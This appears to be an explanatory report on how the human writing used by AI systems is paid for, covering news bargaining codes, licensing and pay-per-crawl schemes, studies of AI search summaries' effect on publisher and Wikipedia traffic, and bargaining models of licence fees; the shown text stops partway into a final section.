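# Paying for the human writing that AI systems depend on: what news bargaining codes and licensing deals show

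## How AI systems use human writing, and how that writing has been paid for

AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini depend on text that people wrote, including news articles, encyclopedia entries, forum posts and books. The companies behind them took most of it from the open web and paid for little of it. Much of that writing already earned money, often from visits to the page, which an AI system's answer can make unnecessary. Before chatbots became popular, publishers and governments were already pressing technology companies to pay for writing, mostly in disputes with Google and Meta over news. The schemes they tried then are now options for paying for the writing that AI systems use.

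### Training and retrieval

During training, a model guesses the next word of a passage, compares its guess with the actual word, and slightly adjusts its internal numbers to make later guesses more accurate. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. The developer could then delete the text and the model would still work. The main stage, pre-training, often takes orders of magnitude more data than the later ones, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (May 2025). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes its training data in *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), its brief in the copyright suits that the New York Times and other news publishers have brought against it. The company says it used a filtered version of Common Crawl, a nonprofit's index of billions of web pages, and added datasets it built from other sites.

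Retrieval happens later, when a user asks a question. In the Copyright Office's example, a user asks which show won the outstanding drama award at the 2024 Emmys. Claude writes a few search queries and sends them to a search engine, the system pulls the full text of the top results (CBS, Billboard and others), and Claude answers with that text as context. Without retrieval, a model has no information about events after its developer collected the training text. OpenAI calls that date the "knowledge cutoff", and added web browsing to ChatGPT in early 2023 to get around it.

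Training and retrieval have quite different economics. A company can keep its copy of an archive and train later models on it, so the archive's owner may never make a second sale to that company. Retrieval needs reporters to keep producing new pages, because last year's crawl doesn't include this morning's council vote.

Payment for an archive also arrives after the work is done. In the New York case, OpenAI says that over 95% of the Times articles at issue are older than OpenAI itself, and that two-thirds appeared before 1981. The company has an interest in stressing their age, and the works listed in a lawsuit aren't a random sample of training data. But paying today for an old work, such as the listed television schedule from the 1976 Winter Olympics, can't affect whether it was written. The money can support new reporting only if the publisher spends it that way, or if writers come to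 expect similar payments for what they write next. Not all training text is old, since developers also want fresh text for each new model, but they can wait longer for it than someone asking about today's news can.

The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, takes a similar position. *Wikimedia Foundation Tries to Save Itself From Oblivion* (Wright, 2026) reports that the foundation filed its own brief in the New York case in October 2026. The foundation argues that training on freely available pages should count as fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission, but that reproducing expressive sources in answers should not.

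### Who paid for writing on the web

Online writing has been funded by advertising, subscriptions and public money, or done without pay. Advertisers pay for views and clicks, so an article that nobody opens earns nothing from advertising. Subscriptions also depend on visits, but less directly. People usually subscribe to a site after coming across it several times, and they cancel when they stop using it.

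WAN-IFRA, the world association of news publishers, puts the industry's yearly revenue at $125.7 billion in its *World Press Trends Outlook 2025-2026*. Print sales and advertising bring in $81.8 billion of that, digital advertising $15.7 billion, and digital subscriptions $10.2 billion. Events, licensing and other business make up the remaining $18 billion. Digital advertising and subscriptions, the income that depends most plainly on web visits, are therefore only about a fifth of the total. That part is growing, though, with digital circulation revenue up almost 8% in a year while print sales and print advertising both shrank. The share is also higher for many individual publishers. The roughly 170 executives WAN-IFRA surveyed said their companies got 31% of their income from digital circulation and advertising, according to Teemu Henriksson's summary of the *Outlook*. Outlets that publish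 only online have no print income to fall back on.

Few people pay for online news. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026* put the share who do at 17% globally and 10% in the UK, according to a journalism blog's notes from the report's launch (One Man and His Blog, 2026). Publishers earn money from other readers mainly through advertising.

Public funding depends less directly on visits. A British household pays the same television licence fee however often it uses the BBC's website, so a lost visit doesn't immediately reduce the BBC's income. Over time, a public broadcaster with few visitors may find its funding harder to defend.

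Wikipedia carries no advertising and relies on donations and on editors who are mostly volunteers, as the Pew Research Center (2026) notes. It still needs visitors, because its volunteers and donors come from its readers. The Wikimedia Foundation has warned that fewer visits may mean fewer of both, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*.

Search engines fitted into this arrangement well enough for about 25 years. They copied pages without paying and sent readers back. Doug Leeds, co-founder of the licensing group Really Simple Licensing, told Marina Adami of the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, that this was the internet's "implied contract". In *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that publishers tolerated and even encouraged indexing because it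 brought traffic, and they see no such exchange with the providers of AI models. At the extreme, they argue, publishers would cut back or stop publishing, leaving both the web and the models short of new writing. Publishers and AI companies dispute how many visits have been lost.

### One local story, from the reporter to the AI answer

In a hypothetical case, a reporter at a small-town daily newspaper sits through a council meeting and learns that the public swimming pool will close in March because its roof is unsafe.

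The paper pays her wages before anyone reads the story. At the expensive end, the New York Times spends close to $2 billion a year to produce about half a million works, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. That is around $4,000 per work. A council story costs far less, but the cost is spread over far fewer readers. When a resident opens the story on the paper's own site, the paper earns a little from advertising and may later gain a subscription.

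When a local paper reports that a town pool has closed, Google's crawler, a program that visits and copies web pages, adds the story to the search index. In most countries Google pays nothing for this, or for showing the headline and a line or two of text in its results. The paper earns advertising money only if a resident clicks through to the story, which they may not do if those lines tell them enough. On the first day Google may show only links, because it switches off AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its results, for some searches about breaking news. The summaries do appear for more contextual questions, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), so a search the following week on why the town's pools keep closing could well produce one.

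Another resident asks ChatGPT when the pool closes. ChatGPT turns the question into a search query, adding details such as the town and the date, and sends it to Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Bing returns links and short snippets, and ChatGPT then requests only the pages that look relevant. It takes a limited excerpt from each page and writes an answer with links to its sources. The resident may be paying OpenAI a monthly subscription, but the paper gets nothing unless the resident follows the link or the paper's owner has a licensing deal. A small paper probably has no deal. Madhav Chinnappa, a former Google executive, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI appears to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher.

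The money can also go to a newsroom that did not do the original reporting. Suppose a regional television station rewrites the paper's story. This is legal because copyright protects the reporter's sentences but not facts such as the closing date. If ChatGPT finds the rewrite and links to it instead of the paper's story, the station gets any clicks or licence fees.

Some months later a crawler collects the story for a training set, and the paper again earns nothing unless it has a licence or wins a lawsuit. By then the pool has closed, so any damage for a story like this one comes from retrieval rather than training.

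Much of the argument in court concerns word-for-word copying, which seems to be rare. OpenAI says its expert found 24 instances in 20 million ChatGPT conversations. Even if that count is right, a newspaper could still lose a visitor who only wanted a fact, such as a date, because ChatGPT can provide it without copying the article's wording.

### Six kinds of scheme

Lawmakers and companies have come up with six main ways to put money back into this chain.

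| Scheme | Who pays | For what act | Who sets the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| News bargaining code: a law that makes large platforms negotiate payment with news publishers | The platform | Carrying or linking to news | The two sides, or usually an arbitrator if talks fail |
| Levy with offset: a charge on a platform's revenue that shrinks as the platform signs deals with publishers | The platform | Doing business in the country above a certain size | The law sets the charge; the two sides set the price of each deal |
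| Press publishers' right: a right, separate from the author's copyright, to charge online services for reusing articles | The online service | Showing or otherwise reusing articles, including longer extracts | The two sides |
| Statutory or collective licence: permission for many works at once, granted by law or sold by a body that shares out the money | Whoever uses the works | The copying that the licence covers | For a statutory licence, the law or an official body; for a collective one, the licensing body and the user |
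| Private licence: a contract between one AI company and one owner of writing | The AI company | Whatever the contract lists, such as training or retrieval | The two sides, usually in confidence |
| Pay per crawl: a charge for each page that a crawler fetches | The crawler's owner | Fetching a page | The website's owner |

Australia and Canada have passed bargaining codes. Arbitration under such a law is often final-offer arbitration, in which each side names one price and the arbitrator must choose one of the two, so an extreme bid is likely to lose. A platform can avoid having to pay for news under a code by removing the news. The levy with offset addresses this weakness by charging the platform on its revenue, which is harder to avoid.

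The European Union created its press publishers' right in a 2019 directive. The right gives publishers a basis for negotiating but sets no price, and the two sides can go years without agreeing on one. In Denmark, nearly the whole news industry bargains through one body, which has interim agreements with Google, Bing and other search engines for the snippets they show. The Reuters Institute reports that the body and Google still disagree about what the content is worth.

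That Danish body also shows why people want collective licences for AI. An AI company can't sign hundreds of thousands of separate contracts, and a small publisher can't bargain alone with OpenAI. Leeds's group has set up a collective of about 1,500 media members to sell access to all their content for a single price, though its licence was not yet active when Adami wrote. Members can withdraw from a collective like this, whereas a statutory licence takes away the owner's power to refuse. The Copyright Office would reserve such compulsory licences for clear market failure, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's summary, *US Copyright Office Releases Long-Awaited Report on Generative AI Training*.

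Pay per crawl, which charges a crawler for each page it requests, needs no new law. Cloudflare, a company whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, sells a version in which the crawler must either signal that it will pay or receive a "payment required" reply with the price. Cloudflare handles the payment, as its *What is Pay Per Crawl?* explains. This is firmer than robots.txt, the file in which a website lists what crawlers may copy, because crawlers can ignore that file. But a charge per page collects nothing when a chatbot uses text from a search engine without requesting the publisher's page. OpenAI says this was the case for over 96% of the copies that the New York publishers attribute to ChatGPT's browsing, which it says were only snippets supplied by Bing.

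### Why the record is mostly about news

News has the longest record, with several years of payments, refusals and withdrawals, because legislators pressed Google and Meta to pay for it years before they turned to AI. They acted because newspapers, which politicians care about, had lost advertising to those companies and were visibly losing jobs.

Other kinds of writing differ from news in ways that limit the comparison. Wikipedia's editors work unpaid, and its licence already lets anyone copy the text with attribution. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and others still pay the Wikimedia Foundation for content to train on, as Wright reports, presumably in large part for reliable delivery. On a forum such as Reddit, users write for nothing and the company signs the licence, so the writers may receive none of the payment. Books earn their money more from sales than from page visits, and most stay useful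 for longer than a news story. The largest AI payment for books so far settled a lawsuit. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, agreed in September 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion, according to PPC Land.

### Two tests for any payment

The first test is whether the money leads to writing that would not exist without it. A payment to a publisher can fail this test, because the publisher might use it to pay down debt or to fund reporters it would have employed anyway.

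The second is whether the writing reaches AI systems, through training or retrieval. If it doesn't, the scheme may still be a good newspaper subsidy, but it doesn't improve AI answers.

A scheme can pass one test and fail the other. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) sets out an economic model of a platform that shares its AI revenue with the creators who supply training data. In this model, once the AI's output is as good as the better creator's, it serves the entire market. The creators still supply text to the AI system, but nobody buys their own work any more. The opposite could also happen. By the end of 2023, according to Reuters Institute research cited by PPC Land, 48% of the most widely used news sites across ten countries were blocking OpenAI's crawlers. A grant to one of those newsrooms could pay for a year of excellent reporting that ChatGPT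 has no permission to fetch.

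## Field experiments and traffic data: what AI answers do to readership and to writing

The argument for making AI companies pay writers usually starts from lost visits to publishers' websites. Researchers have now measured this loss fairly well for Google's AI Overviews. It is less clear how much money publishers lose as a result, and even less clear whether anyone writes less because of it.

### An experiment that hid Google's summaries

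Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran an experiment on 1,065 Americans in January and February 2026. They recruited participants through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, and had them install a Chrome extension that recorded their Google searches and clicks for two weeks. They randomly assigned 396 people to ordinary Google search, 374 to a version in which the extension deleted any AI Overview and moved the other results up, and 295 to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, for every query. Over 95% of people in the first two groups noticed no change or weren't sure, so they probably weren't adjusting their behaviour to suit the researchers.

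Google had a summary for about 42% of searches. People who saw it made 0.38 clicks per search to outside websites, compared with 0.61 for people whose extension hid it, which is the source of the widely cited 38% drop in clicks. The share of searches with no outside click was a third higher with the summary (72%) than without it (54%). On the remaining searches, where the extension had nothing to remove, the two groups clicked about equally often (0.63 and 0.66), as expected if the randomisation worked.

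The loss came almost entirely from summaries at the top of the page, where Google puts more than 80% of them. There the figures were 0.32 clicks with the summary and 0.60 without. When the summary was lower down, hiding it made no difference to clicks. Agarwal and Sen didn't randomise the position, though, so people may have been asking different kinds of question when the summary appeared lower down.

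Across all searches, with or without a summary, people in the ordinary group made 0.52 clicks per search, about 19% fewer than the 0.64 in the hidden-summary group. This is closer to what a typical website would lose. The loss will vary a lot by site because it falls on searches for information. In a revised version of the paper, which revises the 38% loss to 39.8%, summaries were available for 53% of informational searches but only 15% of searches for a particular site and 6% of searches by people who wanted to buy or do something, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren’t Lower Quality*. A site that explains mortgages is therefore much more exposed than a newspaper whose readers type its name into Google.

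Users didn't seem to miss the summaries. Both groups rated their satisfaction with Google and the ease of finding things at about 4 out of 5. People sent to AI Mode gave it around 3, and those who stuck with it clicked even less (0.36 clicks per search). But many people sent to AI Mode uninstalled the extension or got around it, so Agarwal and Sen treat the AI Mode result as exploratory. The experiment covered only two weeks of desktop Chrome use by people who do paid studies.

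*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found a larger gap by following a panel of users without changing what they saw. They clicked a search result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and on 15% of visits to pages without one. Little of this gap seems to come from Google summarising the sort of question that rarely led to clicks anyway, because when the extension in the experiment hid the summaries, people clicked almost as often on those searches as on the rest (0.61 against 0.66). Panel users clicked a source cited in the summary on only 1% of visits to pages with one, which suggests that a citation brings a publisher little traffic.

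### The same articles in English, German and French

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) uses a natural experiment, an event that changes conditions for one group and not for a similar one, because the researchers could not hide summaries from anyone. Google switched on AI Overviews for all American users in May 2024 and in other countries later. English Wikipedia has many American readers, while the German and French editions mostly serve people who did not have the feature yet.

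The researchers used Wikimedia's public counts of how many visitors reach each article from a search engine each month. They matched English articles with the German or French article on the same subject, which gave about 500,000 articles for the German comparison and 530,000 for the French one. Then they compared how each edition's search traffic changed after May 2024. Suppose an article got 1,000 search visits a month in English and 200 in German, and the German figure then fell by 5% to 190. Without AI Overviews, the English figure should also have fallen by 5%, to 950. If it fell to about 898 instead, the estimated effect is the loss of about 52 visits, or 5.45% of 950.

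Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's statistical model does this for all the articles at once. It treats an article's traffic as its usual level, multiplied by a factor for the month and, for English articles from May 2024, by a further factor e^β. Compared with German articles, β was −0.0561, which means a fall of 5.45% (e^−0.0561 = 0.9455). Compared with French articles, the fall was 4.82%. The model gives more weight to articles with more traffic, which makes sense for estimating how many visits Wikipedia lost in total. They estimate that loss at about 100 million visits a month.

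The method assumes that English traffic would otherwise have moved in step with German and French traffic. A test using a false launch date of March 2024 found no significant effect, which is reassuring. But the result doesn't leave a wide margin for other causes of divergence. It holds only if they moved the English edition away from the others by no more than 40% of the largest earlier change for German, and 35% for French.

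The estimated fall also depends on which language editions English Wikipedia is compared with. It was 16.5% against Japanese Wikipedia over a shorter period. A February 2026 draft of the same study estimated about 15%, using all page views rather than search visits and comparing English with Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese. Other papers, including *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), still cite that number. The German and French editions are probably better comparisons because their audiences are more like the English one, so about 5% is the figure to use for now.

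### Why one estimate is 38% and the other 5%

The two figures differ mostly because they have different denominators. The 38% applies to searches where Google had a summary to show. Wikipedia's 5% applies to all visits from search engines, including those by readers outside the United States and those after searches that produced no summary.

A rough calculation shows what could account for the difference between the two numbers. The experiment's 38% loss falls to 19% when measured over all searches. Summaries appeared on 42% of searches in the experiment, but on only about 18% in the audits that Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite. At the audits' rate, the loss over all searches would be about 8%. If we assume that half of English Wikipedia's search visitors are American, the loss would be about 4%.

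The two studies don't contradict each other, but that doesn't show that either estimate is right. Wikipedia's losses ought to be larger because it is full of short facts that a summary can replace, but smaller because it is one of the sources that AI Overviews cite most. Both studies imply bigger losses as Google shows summaries on more searches and in more countries.

### Google's reply

Google disputes that any of this amounts to a serious loss. Reid (2025), head of Google Search, wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* that total clicks to websites had been "relatively stable" over the year and that "quality clicks", where the user doesn't quickly return to Google, had risen slightly. She added that people were searching more and that some traffic had shifted to forums, videos and first-hand reviews. In April 2026 she told a Bloomberg podcast that the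 summaries mainly remove "bounce clicks", where someone opens a page, picks up one fact and leaves. Search Engine Journal noted in *Google Pushes “Bounce Clicks” Explanation For AI Overview Traffic Loss* that Google has published no figures to support this.

Agarwal and Sen's revised paper tests the claim about bounce clicks. Hiding the summaries did not make the average visit look worse, which it should have done if the summaries had mostly removed worthless visits. In both groups, about 4 in 10 clicks led straight back to the results page, about 18% of visits ended within ten seconds without any interaction, and time spent on the site did not differ measurably. If all the extra clicks had been ten-second visits, such visits would have made up around half of the hidden-summary group's total. Even a short visit can be worth something to a publisher, since the page may still load an advertisement.

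The claim that people search more is harder to check. Users in the experiment made about 98 searches each over the two weeks, and hiding the summaries did not measurably change that number. But two weeks is too short for people to form new habits. Reid could be right that total clicks held steady in 2025, because more searches can offset fewer clicks per search. Even so, a site could still lose visits if Google now answers the questions its readers ask.

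Publishers' figures look worse than Google's. Traffic from Google search to publishers worldwide fell by about a third, according to data from the analytics company Chartbeat reported by Search Engine Journal. Digital Content Next, a trade body for large American publishers, found a median fall of 10% among 19 members in May and June 2025. Neither set of figures separates the effect of AI summaries from the effects of changes in Google's rankings or less interest in news.

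### News sites, and what happens when they block AI crawlers

Zhao and Berman (2025), in *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production*, tracked 30 of the largest English-language news sites, including CNN, the New York Times and the BBC. Until May 2024, direct visits to these sites were falling but visits from search were not. After that, both fell. The timing fits the introduction of AI Overviews, Google's search summaries, but Google also made a major change to its ranking system in August 2024. AI Overviews also can't explain the earlier decline in direct visits, because they did not exist yet.

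Zhao and Berman also studied what happened when publishers used robots.txt to tell AI crawlers to stay away. Of the 30 sites, 24 did so at some point, most of them in 2023. They compared each site's weekly visits before and after the block with visits to sites that had not blocked, or had not done so yet. They ended the comparison at May 2024 to exclude the effect of AI Overviews. Blocking reduced a site's visits by about 7% over the first six weeks. The estimate was similar in three traffic datasets. One of them was based on the browsing of real households, so missing robot visits are unlikely to explain the drop.

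This odd result deserves some caution. The loss is clearly above zero at the usual 95% level in only one of the three datasets, and after about 20 weeks the effect is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Zhao and Berman's first draft put the loss at 23%. They found no loss among news sites ranked 101st to 500th. They suggest that chatbots mention a blocked publisher less often, so fewer people think of visiting it. But chatbots sent publishers very few readers in 2023, and 7% within six weeks seems a lot for such an indirect route. In support of the result, they found no comparable drop when they assigned the blocks to random dates.

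If the loss is real, it weakens large publishers in negotiations, because without a deal they would have fewer readers as well as no licence fee. However, the publishers in this study did not block Google's search crawler, so a publisher can't use the 7% figure to predict how many readers it would lose by leaving AI Overviews.

### From lost visits to lost income

Nobody has measured lost income as carefully as lost clicks. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* collects the best-known cases, which are individual publishers' own accounts. The music site Stereogum blamed AI Overviews for the loss of 70% of its advertising revenue, and the travel blog The Planet D shut down after its traffic fell by 90%. These losses are real, but publishers that lost little had no reason to announce it, and a publisher may be wrong about why its site declined.

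Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that Wikipedia's missing visits would have earned $0.9 million to $3.1 million a month if the site carried ordinary display advertising. That is small for one of the ten most visited websites in the world. The estimate leaves out subscriptions and the further pages that visitors would have opened.

The effect on a particular publisher depends on how it earns its money. A hypothetical newspaper might get half its visits from Google and 31% of its income from digital advertising and subscriptions, the average reported by executives WAN-IFRA surveyed. If AI Overviews remove 19% of its search visits, it loses just under 10% of all its visits. If digital income falls in proportion, its total income drops by about 3%. A blog that earns all its money from advertising and gets nearly all its readers from Google would lose close to 19% of its income. The newspaper's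 loss could also grow with time, because people who never visit its site won't subscribe. Agarwal and Sen make this point against paying publishers for each citation, which would replace some advertising money but not the relationship with the reader.

### Whether people write less

The clearest sign of lost writing comes from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares it with similar sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users had little access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was not much help at the time. Activity on Stack Overflow fell 25% relative to those sites and forums within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

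*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) sorts questions posted from 2020 to 2025 by difficulty and by how much material the site already had on the topic. Easy questions declined almost only on topics the site already covered well, where a model had the most material to learn from. Difficult questions increased on all topics. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites research that found a similar pattern among users, with newcomers leaving and experienced contributors staying.

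Forums can shrink for reasons other than AI. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) reports that on a sister site for developers who use the Ethereum blockchain, questions fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, and the typical wait for a first answer grew from about 3 hours to nearly 13. But most of the site's experts had left before ChatGPT could have driven them away. Its most established users wrote 53.5% of accepted answers in 2020 and only 10.9% in 2022.

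The drop in Stack Overflow questions has little to do with lost income. People were never paid to post there, and those who stopped asking did so because a chatbot answered them. Paying the company that owns the site wouldn't bring their questions back. A programmer who asks a chatbot still gets an answer, but nobody else can read the exchange, and other companies' models can't learn from it. This matters less if the missing questions were near-copies of old ones, and the evidence so far suggests that many were.

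*Wikipedia contributions in the wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu and colleagues, 2025) compared Wikipedia articles that overlap with what ChatGPT could produce to articles that don't. Among newly created, popular articles, editing and readership both fell more where the overlap was greater. An older study suggests that losing an audience can itself discourage volunteers. Zhang and Zhu (2011) found that after China's government blocked Chinese Wikipedia in 2005, contributors outside the country, who could still use it, cut their contributions by about 43%. The block removed most of the readers and many fellow editors, so it was a far bigger shock than a 5% fall in search visits. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite Zhang and Zhu's study as a reason to worry, but they did not measure editing.

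Reddit is a counter-example. AI Overviews can cite Reddit's general communities but not its adult ones, although ordinary Google results list both. In *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026) used this difference to compare the two groups, 105,012 communities in all, before and after Google extended AI Overviews to six more countries in August 2024. Comments in the general communities rose by 12% relative to the adult ones. The gain was more than twice as large in communities where people swap opinions and experiences as in those where they mostly look up facts, perhaps because a summary of other people's experiences makes readers want to see the whole discussion. That extra gain disappeared after Google launched AI Mode worldwide in August 2025.

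Adult communities are a doubtful comparison group, though. General communities went from 105 comments a day to 115, while adult ones fell from 32 to 29, and that drop accounts for about a quarter of the estimated effect. Anything else that helped general communities or hurt adult ones in those months would be counted as an effect of AI Overviews. Zhang and colleagues also found no clear change in the number of new posts, so Reddit may have gained comments but not new topics.

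Payment schemes are supposed to help professional writing, but the evidence that it has declined is weak. Zhao and Berman counted job advertisements at news publishers and found that those for writers and editors had fallen more slowly than those for other staff since late 2022. They found no growth in text. The number of article sections in the publishers' page code fell by 31% relative to large retail sites, while buttons, forms and advertising technology all increased. But a redesign can change that count without removing any stories, and the drop is only marginally significant once they correct for the number of things they tested. These publishers are also some of the largest in the world, and the study contains little about local papers, which have less money to absorb a loss.

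Some creators may also stop because they object to an AI company using their work. Peukert and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data*, studied Unsplash, where photographers share pictures for free. In 2020 the site released 25,000 of these pictures as a dataset for AI research, including commercial use. Photographers whose pictures were in the dataset left at a higher rate than the others and uploaded new work more slowly, and professionals reacted most strongly. Lost sales on Unsplash can't explain this, because the photographers had been giving their pictures away. They may have feared competition from the resulting systems or resented the use itself. A licence fee might have kept some of them, but the study did not test one.

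## Economic models: when payment leads to more writing and when it does not

A licence fee can keep someone writing only if it is big enough to matter and reaches the person who decides what to write. Bargaining theory gives a first estimate of the fee, which is sometimes negative, meaning that the publisher would pay the platform.

### Splitting the gain from a deal

Suppose a platform gains P from a deal to carry a publisher's work, and the publisher gains N, for instance because the platform sends it readers. Each gain is measured against that side's outside option, which is what it gets if there is no deal. If the platform pays T, it comes out ahead by P − T and the publisher by N + T. In the standard model, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950, two sides of equal bargaining strength gain equally. Setting P − T equal to N + T gives:

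T = (P − N) / 2

With P = 10 and N = 4, the platform pays the publisher 3 and each side gains 7. With P = 1 and N = 4, T is −1.5, so the publisher pays the platform 1.5 and each side gains 2.5. The publisher pays because it has more to lose if the talks fail, much as food makers pay supermarkets for good shelf space.

A government can change the result by making it expensive for the platform to have no deal. If the platform owes a charge L unless it signs, a deal is worth P + L to it, and the payment becomes:

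T = (P + L − N) / 2

With P = 1, L = 5 and N = 4, the platform now pays the publisher 1, although the news is worth no more to the platform than before. Australia's levy with offset relies on this effect.

A platform won't pay more than P + L. If P = 1 and there is no charge, a law that requires a payment of 2 makes dropping the news cheaper than paying. Sandrini and Somogyi (2026), in *News Media Bargaining Codes*, get a similar result from a fuller model in which advertisers divide their spending between a social media platform and a news site. The platform may voluntarily pay something towards news, but too little. If the law requires more than a certain amount, the platform can credibly threaten to remove news altogether.

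### When the text is already free to copy

An AI company's gain from a deal is how much better off it is with a licence than without one, and it may be able to get the text either way. Say a newspaper's articles are worth 10 to the company. If it can crawl them with no legal risk, it already has the 10, so permission adds nothing and P is 0 unless the newspaper offers something extra, such as a faster feed or pages behind a paywall. The readers the newspaper loses to AI answers don't raise the fee either, because it loses them with or without a deal.

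A lawsuit changes this. If there is a 20% chance that a court will order the company to pay 15, a deal saves the company an expected 3. The paper gives up a legal claim worth 3, so N is −3. The licence fee is then T = (3 + 3)/2 = 3, which equals the expected damages.

If the paper can keep the crawler out, P goes back up to 10. Lost readers now count too, because the paper loses them only if it signs. If they are worth 2, then N = −2 and the fee is 6. But if the company can get 9 of the 10 from another outlet, P is only 1. The readers then probably leave whether or not the paper signs, so N is 0 and the fee falls to 0.5. The newspaper's articles are equally good in all these cases. The fee depends on whether the paper can refuse access and how much the company would lose if it did.

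### An estimate of what Google and Facebook owe

*Paying for News* (Holder, Mateen and colleagues, 2023) used bargaining theory to estimate that the two platforms would owe American publishers $11.9 billion to $13.9 billion a year under a proposed bargaining law. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investment firm, funded part of the research.

For Facebook, they started with the $53 billion that its parent company, Meta, earned from advertising to users in the United States and Canada in 2022. They attributed 59% of that to Facebook and 94% of the result to the United States. Survey data suggested that people spend 13.2% of their Facebook time on news. Multiplying these gives about $3.9 billion, and half of that is $1.9 billion.

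For Google, they started with roughly $57 billion of American search advertising and assumed that half of it came from searches for information. They used a Swiss study's estimate that 70% of the demand in such searches was for results from news media. That makes about $20 billion, and an equal split gives publishers $10 billion. If searches for information are 60% of the total, the publishers' share is about $12 billion.

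Other measures of the importance of news give much smaller totals. A Canadian study that Holder and colleagues cite found that news accounted for 5.3% of interactions in a sample of Facebook posts, which would cut Facebook's bill to about $0.8 billion. Australia's competition regulator found that 8% to 14% of Google searches brought up its "Top Stories" box. Using that range instead of 35% puts Google's bill at $2.3 billion to $4 billion, which is probably too low because news also appears in ordinary search results.

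A bigger problem is that the calculation halves P without first subtracting N, the benefit publishers already get from the platforms, such as readers. Holder and colleagues accept that payments should be net of this benefit, but they had no reliable American figure for it. With an equal split, every dollar of benefit to publishers should reduce the payment by 50 cents.

Their P is also doubtful, because they call news a "must-have" and assume the platform would lose all the advertising revenue that goes with it if the news were gone. But someone who finds no news on Facebook may look at more holiday photos and see just as many advertisements. Removing the news, as platforms have done in several countries, is the direct way to test this.

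In a newspaper article, Mateen, Tabakovic and colleagues (2023) suggested that the method could also help publishers deal with language models such as the one behind ChatGPT. The same difficulty would arise there, since a subscriber who uses a chatbot for letters and computer code as well as news is unlikely to cancel over the loss of one newspaper.

### The case that publishers owe the platforms

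In *News publishers, digital platforms, and bargaining codes*, a 2025 paper for the International Center for Law & Economics, Colangelo argues that publishers may gain more from platforms than they lose. If so, any payment should perhaps go from publishers to platforms. The centre says its funders include companies with interests on both sides.

Colangelo reads five studies, covering Spain, Germany, Brazil and the United States, as evidence against the claim that platforms free-ride on publishers' work. For example, after Google closed its news service in Spain in 2014, people read less news overall, and smaller publishers suffered disproportionately.

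These studies are about links, headlines and short extracts, which usually leave the reader with a reason to click. An AI summary can remove that reason, and in Agarwal and Sen's experiment the summaries cut clicks by 38%. N could easily be positive for a link and negative for an AI answer, so we can't conclude much about chatbots from this evidence.

Colangelo's argument about levies is stronger. If a platform owes a charge even when it carries no news, the payment can't be compensation for using news. In the example with L = 5, the publisher receives money only because of the charge, so the money is a subsidy for journalism, funded by technology companies. The subsidy may still be good policy, but the argument for it has to be that the journalism is worth subsidising. Colangelo also warns that platforms will sign only with large publishers to avoid the cost of many separate negotiations.

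### Paying for the archive or for the next story

Even a large payment may not lead to new work. For example, a newspaper might consider an investigation that would cost $20,000 and bring in $15,000 from readers and advertisers. If an AI company then pays the paper $1 million for its archive, the editor may go ahead out of conviction or because the paper now has the cash, but the investigation would still lose $5,000. A fee of $6,000 for each new investigation would turn that loss into a $1,000 gain, at a tiny fraction of what the archive deal cost.

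In *News Bargaining Codes*, Angelucci (2023) commented on an earlier version of Sandrini and Somogyi's model and asked whether lump sums give publishers an effective incentive to produce content. He also asked whether platforms and publishers could ever agree on a measure of news quality, which they would need for payments to reward better work. In a student paper, Geoffrey Go found that a bargaining code always makes the publisher better off but increases the joint incentive to invest only under certain conditions.

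A payment for a newspaper's archive does lead to more writing if the newspaper would otherwise have closed. Contracts can also make future payments depend on new work. If a licence runs for three years and the AI company will renew only with publishers that still produce useful work, reporting done during those years affects the next fee.

Some campaigners would rather write the condition into law. Anya Schiffrin, one of Holder's co-authors, helped draft principles that require publishers to spend platform money on news, according to Poynter (2024). The purpose of such a rule is hard to enforce, because a publisher can comply by spending the money on wages for reporters it already employs.

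### Why each AI company would rather a rival paid

A local newsroom might cost $6 million a year to run and produce reporting worth $4 million a year to each of three AI companies. The combined $12 million is twice the cost, but no company would fund the newsroom alone. If two companies pay $3 million each, they each gain $1 million after paying, while the third crawls the same open pages for free and gains the full $4 million. Each company would therefore prefer that the other two pay, and the newsroom may close while they wait for one another.

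The newsroom could block companies that don't pay, but the third company can still get the facts from outlets that repeat them. An exclusive deal has the same weakness and also keeps the articles from the other companies' users. A levy on all three companies, or a collective licence that all three must buy, addresses the problem more directly.

### A model in which payment shrinks creators' sales

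*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Lijuan Luo and colleagues, November 2026) is about marketplaces such as Shutterstock, which sells photographers' pictures and also offers an AI image generator trained on them. Its economic model has one such platform and two creators with different styles, one of whom produces better work.

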